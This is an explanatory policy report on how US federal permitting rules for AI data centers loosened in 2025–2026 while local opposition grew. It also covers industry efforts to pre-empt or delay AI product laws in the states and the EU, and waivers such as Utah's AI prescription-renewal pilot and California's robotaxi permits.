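Since early 2025, AI developers, the Trump administration and Congress have tried to speed up approvals for data centers or for the power lines and plants that supply them. Over the same period, most Americans came to oppose having a data center near their homes. As a result, federal rules have so far loosened while local rules have tightened.

### What the industry asked for

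In July 2025 Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, which estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, about as much as 50 large nuclear reactors provide. The company wanted the government to open federal land to data centers, review the environmental effects of many similar projects at once, and speed up transmission lines and grid connections.

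Reviewing similar projects together can save time with little loss of scrutiny, as long as someone checks whether a particular site is unusual, which nobody did for the Macondo oil well. Building on federal land is a bigger step, because local zoning has much less force there and neighbors could lose the hearing where they would have objected.

The number of groups that reported lobbying on data centers doubled in a year, and a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, formed in October 2026. These are signs of effort, but they don't show that the lobbying had any influence. Lobbying on data centers also isn't always in favor of them, since electric utilities and environmental groups have their own positions.

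### What Congress changed

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). President Trump signed it on December 3, 2026. The bill as introduced in September has titles on NEPA, clean water, endangered species, electric transmission and historic preservation, but none on the Clean Air Act or local zoning (U.S. Senate, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026). A data center on private land rarely needs NEPA review, so the law would help it mainly by speeding up the pipelines, transmission lines and power plants that serve it.

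Congress had already set time limits for NEPA reviews in 2023, normally one year for a short assessment and two for a full impact statement. The September bill added deadlines for intermediate steps and let the applicant enforce them in court, according to Bookbinder (2026), a lawyer who opposed it. It would also penalize late agencies by requiring their senior career officials to spend at least half of each week catching up and barring the agency's head from traveling more than 25 miles on official business until the work was done.

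A deadline can save time without weakening a review if the agency has enough people to meet it. The FDA got money for more reviewers along with its deadlines in 1992, while the Minerals Management Service had 30 days to judge a deep-water well and relied on an old exclusion. The September text includes a Permitting Improvement Fund, and whether agencies can work faster without weakening their reviews depends heavily on how much money Congress puts into it.

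The bill would also reduce the number of NEPA reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), a state, tribal or other federal review could replace a NEPA review if it served the same function. That avoids duplication if the other review is careful, but Bookbinder objects that the bill did not require it to be adequate. An agency could also combine several categorical exclusions to cover one project, but it couldn't combine exclusions that have size or cost limits to approve a project larger than those limits allow.

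Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Geman (2026), in *Trump signs landmark energy permitting bill into law*, expects new lobbying battles over the new procedures. These battles will be over technical details, where companies probably have more influence than they do over a well-publicized bill.

### Limits on lawsuits

The law's biggest change to NEPA concerns what opponents can do after an agency finishes a review:

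| Rule | Before | Now | Effect on scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Up to six years | 150 days | Small loss |
| Who can sue | People the decision injured | People who raised the issue in comments and allege direct harm | Moderate loss |
| Halting work before a ruling | Possible | Not for a NEPA violation alone | Large loss |
| If the review was flawed | Court could cancel the approval | Agency fixes the review while the project goes ahead | Large loss |

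Bookbinder considers the 150-day limit on filing suit, down from six years, one of the lesser problems. People who took part in a review can decide within that time whether to sue, and they already try to file quickly. The limit therefore saves less time than the size of the cut suggests, and it reduces scrutiny only slightly. It mainly hurts people who first hear about a project when construction begins.

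The rule on who can sue is meant to make people raise a problem while the agency can still fix it, which is reasonable. But suppose one resident comments on a pipeline's noise and another on its risk to groundwater. If the second resident doesn't sue, the first can't sue over the groundwater, even if the agency's answer was plainly wrong.

The new law's most important change is that it ends the courts' power to stop a project. Joule Post cites a Breakthrough Institute study of appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022, in which agencies won 71 percent of NEPA challenges to energy projects. Litigation still delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Where the agency won, a project may have waited years over a review that the court accepted, and sparing such projects that delay is a real gain. But the law also lets a project go ahead when the agency loses, as it did in the other 29 percent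 of cases.

Congress could have told the courts to decide all 100 cases sooner and left them free to stop the 29. A 2024 Senate bill came closer to this. It would have required courts to hear such cases quickly and given agencies no more than 180 days to correct a flawed decision, according to Friends of the Earth's *Final Summary and Analysis of Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024* (2024).

Under the new law, the pipeline may be half built by the time an agency has corrected its review. Officials would then find it hard to refuse it. The EPA used to object to construction before an air permit for the same reason. Bookbinder adds that agencies will have little reason to review carefully when a bad review poses no risk to the project. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that the law will be almost impossible to enforce against officials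 who act in bad faith.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests, for two reasons. First, Bookbinder concedes that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA flaws, because the agency usually reaches the same decision again. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to give agencies' reviews "substantial deference". Second, opponents can still use other laws, such as those that directly protect water or wildlife. These were always a stronger basis for stopping a project than NEPA, which only requires officials to study a harm. The law firm Arnold & Porter examined the bill for C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of a climate policy group, and concluded that courts can still do about as much as before when a project breaks one of these laws, with some exceptions.

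### Permits that a later government may not be able to change

The law limits the federal government's power to revoke or change permits it has already given to private projects. Geman reports that renewable energy groups and many Democrats wanted this limit because the Trump administration had obstructed wind and solar projects. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) presents the restriction as a remedy for political abuse that threatens every kind of infrastructure.

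A rule that protects permits for sound wind farms from a hostile president also makes it harder for a careful president to correct bad permits. According to Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the September version of the bill covered every type of private project, including data centers on public land, and had no exception for permits that a later administration finds were granted illegally. Bookbinder argued that the government could never make such permits more protective, whatever it learned afterwards.

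Seventeen state attorneys general raised similar concerns in November. Arnold & Porter replied that the Senate-passed version exempts court orders and actions "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", and that this exemption covers new rules that apply to everyone. C2ES Action, which supported the bill, paid for the analysis, but the exemption does seem broad. If courts read it narrowly, Bookbinder's warning will look much more accurate.

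This provision could matter more in the long run than the 150-day limit. After past disasters, governments usually repaired a weakened rule within three years. Under a narrow reading, Congress or an agency could still write stricter rules for new projects, but projects that already had permits might keep operating under the old terms for decades.

### States and tribes

Under the Clean Water Act, a state can block many federally approved projects by refusing to certify that they meet its water standards. A state now needs clear and convincing evidence to refuse. For certain gas and transmission projects, it also has to decide within nine months.

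Suppose a state's scientists are 65 percent sure that a pipeline will damage a river. That would meet a "more likely than not" standard, but probably not the new one. Arnold & Porter expects the higher standard to be meaningful but not insurmountable. The change clearly erodes state review, because a state can be right about the danger and still be unable to act on it.

Tribes objected to changes to the National Historic Preservation Act, which requires federal agencies to consider a project's effects on historic and sacred places. Money is a poor remedy for damage to places such as burial grounds, which can't be rebuilt. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada senator who favors faster permitting but voted against the bill. She said it ignored tribes' input and threatened their sovereignty.

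### The case for building faster

Clean power projects also face long waits to connect to the grid. At the end of 2024, about 2,290 gigawatts of power plants and batteries were waiting to connect to the American grid, nearly twice the capacity of all the plants then operating. Many of those proposals will never go ahead, but Joule Post reports that the typical completed project took about four and a half years from request to operation.

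Lawsuits add to the wait. Joule Post cites a 2025 Resources for the Future study of solar and wind projects that went through a full impact statement. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. Challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a 15-month delay reduces a project's value by about 12 percent. The lawsuits probably don't account for the whole gap, because people are more likely to sue over large and complicated projects, which take longer anyway.

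King, Bower and colleagues modeled parts of the September bill in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (2026). They estimated that it would add 17 to 249 gigawatts of clean power by 2040, save the average household $50 to $78 a year on electricity, cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 148 million tons a year, and raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8 to 15 percent. The ranges for clean power and emissions are so wide that the bill could help the climate substantially or hardly at all.

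The environmental group NRDC had hoped to support the bill but concluded that it lacked most of the fixes NRDC had suggested. NRDC's *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) argues that the favorable models credit the bill with regional grid planning that an existing federal order already requires, and that they underestimate the administration's willingness to keep obstructing renewables. It also notes that all the models, including NRDC's, leave out harm to health. NRDC still found modest emissions benefits from transmission reform, and Earthjustice praised the bill's transmission provisions.

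The supporters are right that the country needs more transmission lines and that permits slow them down. That justifies the parts of the law that speed up the planning and approval of lines, but it doesn't by itself justify letting a mine or a pipeline go ahead after a court has found its review inadequate.

### Who pays for the grid

A new data center may need costly power lines, and utilities often spread the cost across all their customers. The law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their own electricity and grid upgrades. Utilities would charge these data centers more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges.

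Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs, about $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards reports that the estimate covers a decade. If all $35 billion went to the country's roughly 130 million households, each would save about $27 a year.

*BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (Cha and Kircher, 2026) told congressional staff that the bill's savings would be small or nonexistent and that it would speed up data centers against voters' wishes. Many states were already doing something similar. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) relays a consultancy's view that a federal rule would "largely reinforce" a change already under way.

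Few members of Congress wanted to defend cheap grid access for data centers. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a separate bill to make them pay for power grid upgrades (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat and one of the permitting law's four sponsors, blocked it because it didn't go far enough, according to *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (CBS News, 2026).

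Peltzman's model predicts this combination of faster approvals and higher charges when a politician needs support from both an industry and its customers. The industry may still gain far more from the faster approvals than it pays in charges. Suppose the new charges cost a $10 billion data center $100 million a year for ten years, which is worth about $630 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. If the project also loses 30 percent of its value per year while it waits, opening two months sooner would make up for the charges. If it doesn't lose value, the developer would need to open about eight months sooner.

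The charge could discourage some bad projects by making developers pay costs they used to pass on, but it isn't an institutional brake, because it doesn't give anyone the power to delay or refuse a project.

### How much of the pressure came from AI

Most of the law's ideas predate the recent surge in data center construction. Congress had already eased permitting in 2005, 2015 and 2023. Geman calls the law the culmination of a "years-long K Street effort" (that is, by Washington lobbyists) to make it easier to build everything from factories to telecommunications networks.

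AI companies were probably not the main drafters of the 2026 law. The best evidence is the 150-day limit, the law's most famous number, which was already in a 2024 Senate bill that never became law. The limit was also in the SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *SPEED Act Passes in House Despite Changes That Threaten Clean Power Projects*.

AI helps explain why the bill passed when it did. Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills*, expect data centers to cause 61 to 70 percent of the growth in American electricity demand from 2025 to 2035. Rising demand pushes up bills, which gave politicians in both parties a reason to act. The rule on grid costs would almost certainly not exist without AI. That rule also gave Democrats who had just campaigned on electricity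 prices something to vote for, and 15 Democratic senators backed the bill.

Claims by politicians and campaigners about AI's role are less reliable. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) describes a leaked transcript that shows opponents planning, only hours after the bill came out, to make data centers part of their case against it. Some supporters replied that the bill wouldn't help data centers at all. Heatmap rejects both that claim and the idea that the bill was simply a gift to the industry.

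The history resembles that of airline deregulation, where experts had worked out a proposal years before inflation made it urgent. Here, the urgency came from rising electricity demand. Fossil fuel companies, renewable energy companies and many unions also supported the law, so it might well have passed even if AI firms had stayed silent, perhaps a few years later.

AI probably had more influence at the EPA, which in February 2025 named making the United States the AI capital of the world as one of its five priorities. But some of the agency's ideas are old too. Its proposal to let companies start building before they have an air permit resembles draft guidance from 2020.

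### The EPA's changes to air permits

The EPA could act without Congress, so its changes had far fewer veto points to pass:

| Change | What it does | Effect on scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Early construction (proposed May 2026) | Lets companies build parts that emit nothing before they have a permit | Same review, but harder to refuse |
| Public participation (proposed July 2026) | Lets states drop notice and comment for some minor permits | Fewer people can point out errors |
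| Off-grid power plants (guidance, July 2026) | Says the Acid Rain Program doesn't cover them | Less emissions data |
| Temporary turbines (final rule, January 2026) | Sets easier emission limits for up to two years | Weaker limits, but permits still apply |

The change for off-grid plants could matter more for monitoring than for acid rain, because natural gas contains little sulfur. The Acid Rain Program makes plants measure their emissions continuously and report them to the EPA, which publishes the figures. Off-grid plants still need air permits, which may require some monitoring. If the permits require less than the program does, neighbors and researchers will find it harder to tell whether a plant is keeping within its limits.

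Early construction would probably save the most time, since a data center might open months earlier, and that makes it the hardest of the four changes to judge. If officials would have approved nearly every such plant anyway, the public gains the time and loses little. If they would have refused or required changes to one in ten, the public loses much more, because officials would hesitate to stop those plants once construction had begun.

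### xAI's turbines

The rule on temporary turbines followed a dispute in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a large data center there and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permit. The county health department accepted that the turbines didn't need a permit if they were temporary and stayed for less than a year.

In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 turbines at xAI's site from the air. Thermal images suggested that 33 were running. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it planned to sue xAI under the Clean Air Act. In July, about a year after the first turbines arrived, the county issued a permit for 15 of them.

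xAI's argument depended on treating the turbines as movable engines, like those in construction equipment, instead of as a power plant. The EPA rejected this reading in its January 2026 rule and confirmed that even temporary turbines may need air permits. That is a notable result, given how much the administration wanted more data centers. It came too late to affect the first year of pollution in Memphis, though, and the same rule gave temporary turbines easier emission limits.

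By then xAI was also running turbines without permits across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators again considered them temporary. The NAACP sued over the Southaven turbines in 2026. The dispute shows how an activity that starts before approval becomes hard to stop, because ordering the turbines off would have meant shutting down a working data center.

A developer can also stay within the rules by designing a project to fall just below a threshold. Regulators set one data center's permit limit at 49.97 tons of pollution a year, 60 pounds below the 50 tons that would have triggered a stricter review.

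Such a permit can be legitimate. The limit is binding, so a developer whose equipment could have emitted 80 tons has to run it less or clean up its emissions more, which is one purpose of a threshold. However, officials usually calculate a plant's emissions in advance from its expected operating hours and an estimated rate of pollution, and an error of a tenth of a percent would put this plant over the threshold. The permit therefore protects people only if someone measures what comes out of the stacks, which is a good reason not to reduce monitoring.

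### Voters push back

In Heatmap's polling, the share of Americans who would oppose a data center near their home rose from 42 percent in 2025 to 71 percent in 2026. A 2026 Gallup poll also found roughly 70 percent opposed. People dislike living near most industrial buildings, so the rise in opposition is more informative than its level.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These places aren't typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already care about the issue. Still, the results suggest that the industry can't reliably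 win local votes with money.

Opponents have also won in court. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan to build data centers on about 2,000 acres near a Civil War battlefield, because the county hadn't given proper notice of the hearing. The 2026 permitting law keeps an approval in force while officials correct a flawed NEPA review, but it doesn't affect cases like this, which concern local zoning and state law.

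The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also resisted some of the pressure. In June 2026 it ordered grid operators to fix their rules on data centers, but it stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*.

Stricter local rules don't always improve scrutiny. Studying each proposal lets a town reject the harmful data centers, while a ban on all of them also blocks the harmless ones. A ban may still be sensible for residents who expect noise, higher bills and few jobs, but it also pushes the project and its pollution somewhere else.

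### Why federal and local rules can move in opposite directions

A data center's benefits spread across the country, while its noise, traffic and much of its pollution stay nearby. A senator can favor more data centers without choosing where they go, but a county commissioner has to vote on a specific site and then answer to the people who live beside it. The 2026 law left local zoning alone, so Congress could please developers without overruling those commissioners.

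Each side also has a reason to move to the level of government where it does better. Opponents who can no longer stop a pipeline with a NEPA lawsuit have more reason to fight the data center at a zoning hearing. Losing zoning votes gives developers more reason to ask for federal land or for state laws that override local zoning, such as West Virginia's.

A project needs all its approvals, so loosening one rule may not make up for tightening another. The industry could get most of the federal changes it wants and still find it harder to build if local approvals become harder to get. Suppose a data center has a 70 percent chance of getting its federal and state approvals and an 80 percent chance of getting its local ones, for a combined chance of 56 percent. If the first rises to 90 percent and the second falls to 50 percent, the combined chance drops to 45 percent.

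However, developers can choose their sites and will tend to avoid towns that organize against them. Many will look for land that already has the right zoning, where the project may not need a public hearing. In those places, the air permit is neighbors' main protection, and the EPA has proposed making the permit's notice and comment period optional.

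## Attempts to block, delay or waive laws on AI products

The United States requires no general license to release an AI model, although data centers need permits of kinds that existed before the AI industry. Firms that want fewer rules on their products have therefore mostly tried to stop new laws, most of which come from the states. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy usually have the advantage, which should help these firms. But the quickest way to stop all 50 state legislatures from passing such laws is a new federal law, and firms that seek one are themselves trying to change existing policy.

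### Two defeats in Congress

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would have stopped states from enforcing nearly every law written specifically for AI and replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that opponents included state lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties.

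The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank, explains that, unlike ordinary pre-emption, a moratorium only pauses states' authority and requires no federal standard to replace their laws. Pre-emption can also leave states some authority. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, federal standards set a minimum and states may adopt stronger protections.

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Congress left the preemption measure out of its annual defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

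### Why an order can't cancel a state law

The Constitution's supremacy clause puts federal law above state law. Federal law here means the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. If Congress hasn't passed a law that conflicts with a state's AI law, the president can't override the state law with an executive order.

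The December order therefore relied mainly on lawsuits and money. It required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The task force has to convince a judge that a state law conflicts with an act of Congress or with the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states.

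In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comments on a draft policy statement. In it, the FTC argued that existing federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. Courts are free to disagree with an agency's reading of the law in a policy statement. As of the end of November, neither the task force's work nor the FTC's argument had led to a ruling.

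### Threats that worked without a ruling

The order affected legislators more than judges. In March 2026 Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, promoted a bill to regulate advanced AI models and companion chatbots. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he backed an amendment that removed the part on advanced models. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that similar bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed under federal pressure.

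In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funding. A legislator who saw only a 20 percent chance of losing the money would still have faced an expected loss of $180 million. Few AI bills offer a benefit that large, so a threat to funding can sway legislators even when its legal basis is weak.

A 2024 Colorado act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Fortune (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had also pressed for a weaker law.

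The White House's pressure has had clear limits. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, the direct political pressure fell on Republican allies. Illinois, which Democrats control, passed a law on advanced models anyway. The order also exempted child safety, so states kept passing laws on chatbots for children. Many state bills fail every year without White House pressure, so some of those that stalled would probably have stalled regardless.

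### From a three-year override to a federal minimum

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. It would also have moved the safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

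Unlike the moratorium, this draft offered a federal requirement in return for overriding state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override. State legislators of both parties have an interest in keeping their powers, which helps explain why pre-emption does so badly even when Republicans control Congress.

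In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the bill would stop states from adding duties for AI developers in three areas connected to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws, such as those against fraud.

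The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The largest developers would need continuing assessment by an independent organization licensed by the government. Suspension by the secretary would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of such a risk, so no other federal agency could step in if a secretary sympathetic to the industry declined to act.

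On November 19 Trahan proposed going further and letting stricter state laws stand. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and a state gave them three, the state might not be able to enforce its deadline under the July text, but it could under Trahan's revision. The revision would protect people in states with weak laws or none, but it would remove most of the uniformity that companies wanted.

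### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients. Trump can still veto bills, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate.

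Neither party can therefore write the federal standard alone. Londono hopes this will produce a light-touch compromise. If it produces deadlock instead, state laws will stay in force, protected by the same veto points that usually protect federal rules. Meanwhile, the administration can keep suing states and threatening their funding.

The new majorities will also be able to issue subpoenas. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask whether industry pressure influenced decisions on exporting AI chips. Hearings on this question could produce the evidence of intent and effect that Carpenter and Moss require for an allegation of regulatory capture.

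### How companies' positions differ and change

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licenses. Two years later, when a senator asked him about requiring government approval in advance, as Europe was said to do, Altman replied that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. The licensing proposal might have kept smaller rivals out, as Stigler's theory would predict, but by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models often and had more to lose from waiting for approval.

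California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the subject. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, though his company xAI later sued Colorado over a different kind of AI law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

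A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI didn't and asked California to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead.

Anthropic had published its own safety framework in 2023, so SB 53 required little change from it and made competitors do something similar. Its endorsement of the bill could still be sincere, because a company that believes in a precaution has good reason to want its rivals to share the burden of taking it.

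### Election spending in 2026

The same split appeared in the elections. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the tracker cited in Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit connected to Public First, on condition that the money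 not go to elections.

| Race | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | – | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
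| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |

Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, and that one race took about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future got the result it had paid for, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The South Carolina money may even have backfired, since Graham's opponent used it to call her "Data Center Darline". (Estimates of that spending vary. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, put it at nearly $4.1 million.)

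A super PAC's win count can overstate its power, because the PAC can give small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

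The industry's spending may have a deterrent effect that election results don't show. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. But the threat is weaker when the same bill can attract $15 million in support and when voters dislike the donors.

### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI for tasks such as hiring, credit scoring and grading students as high-risk. Companies that sell such systems must control the risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and check that the system complies before it goes on the market. In most cases the company does the check itself. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, and a year later for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

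In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said publicly that it would not pause the Act. In November, however, it proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties until it had confirmed that the supporting technical standards were ready. The duties would start by December 2027 at the latest for most systems and by August 2028 for products.

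The European Parliament and the national governments agreed on the final terms in May 2026. They fixed the starting dates at the latest dates the Commission had proposed, which delayed the rules by 16 months for most high-risk systems and 12 months for products. They also kept a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to drop and added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

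The Commission had a good reason for some delay, because the standards were late and companies would have had to comply without knowing what they required. Fixed dates are better than the original proposal, since engineers from the affected companies help write the standards and could have postponed the law by working slowly. But the act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The delay could therefore exempt some products for years, such as a hiring tool first sold in 2027.

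The digital industry lobbied heavily for looser rules. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, added up companies' entries in the EU's lobbying register and found that the industry was spending €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. These totals cover lobbying on every digital law, not just the AI Act, and rely on figures that companies report themselves. They also don't show how much of the delay came from lobbying and how much from the missing standards.

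### Waivers for licensed work

A waiver lets one company do something that the law otherwise reserves for license holders. Utah's AI office can suspend particular state rules for a company temporarily and with conditions. In January 2026, it announced an agreement with the startup Doctronic that allows the company's AI system to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one.

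The waiver covers about 190 common medicines and excludes opioids, drugs for attention disorders and injections. The AI can only renew prescriptions that a human clinician wrote. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acts alone, and Doctronic had to buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

Those 250 reviews would catch a common error but could easily miss a rare one. If the system makes a dangerous mistake with probability p, the chance that n reviews contain none is

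(1 − p)^n.

If one in every 1,000 renewals contained a dangerous mistake, a review of 250 renewals would have a 78 percent chance of finding none. At that rate, a million renewals would include about 1,000 dangerous mistakes. Regulators would also need to know how often doctors make such mistakes, since a busy doctor who renews a prescription in 20 seconds may do no better.

Doctronic's main evidence at launch was that its system had agreed with doctors on treatment in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. The figure came from the company, concerned a different task, and measured agreement rather than patients' health. The American Medical Association warned that using AI without doctors' involvement could endanger patients. This concern is serious, and doctors have relevant expertise as well as a financial interest in the matter.

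In California, a driverless taxi company needs a permit from one state agency to put its cars on the road and a permit from another to charge passengers. In August 2023 the second agency let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco, although city officials complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines. That October, a car driven by a person knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

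Waymo kept its permits. A study by its researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to federal regulators, so outsiders can check much of the data. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars passed stopped school buses.

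New York has been much more cautious. In 2025 New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless taxi service outside the city, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature.

### The deployers' best case

AI deployers' most persuasive argument is that making them wait for permission leads to deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars drove a tenth of all miles and had half the death rate of human drivers, a rule that delayed them for a year without making them safer would result in about 2,000 more deaths. Those deaths would get less attention than the pedestrian whom a robot taxi dragged, because no one could tell which victims the cars would have saved.

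Companies also argue that state laws conflict and that small firms can't afford to follow all of them. If 20 states each required a separate $50,000 audit, the total of $1 million would be half the revenue of a startup that earns $2 million a year, but a negligible expense for Google.

The reply to the first argument is that permits helped show which cars were safe. California could stop Cruise without stopping Waymo because each company had its own permit. Neither a blanket waiver nor a ban would have let the state treat the two companies differently. The argument about saving lives is therefore a strong objection to New York's position but a weak one to California's.

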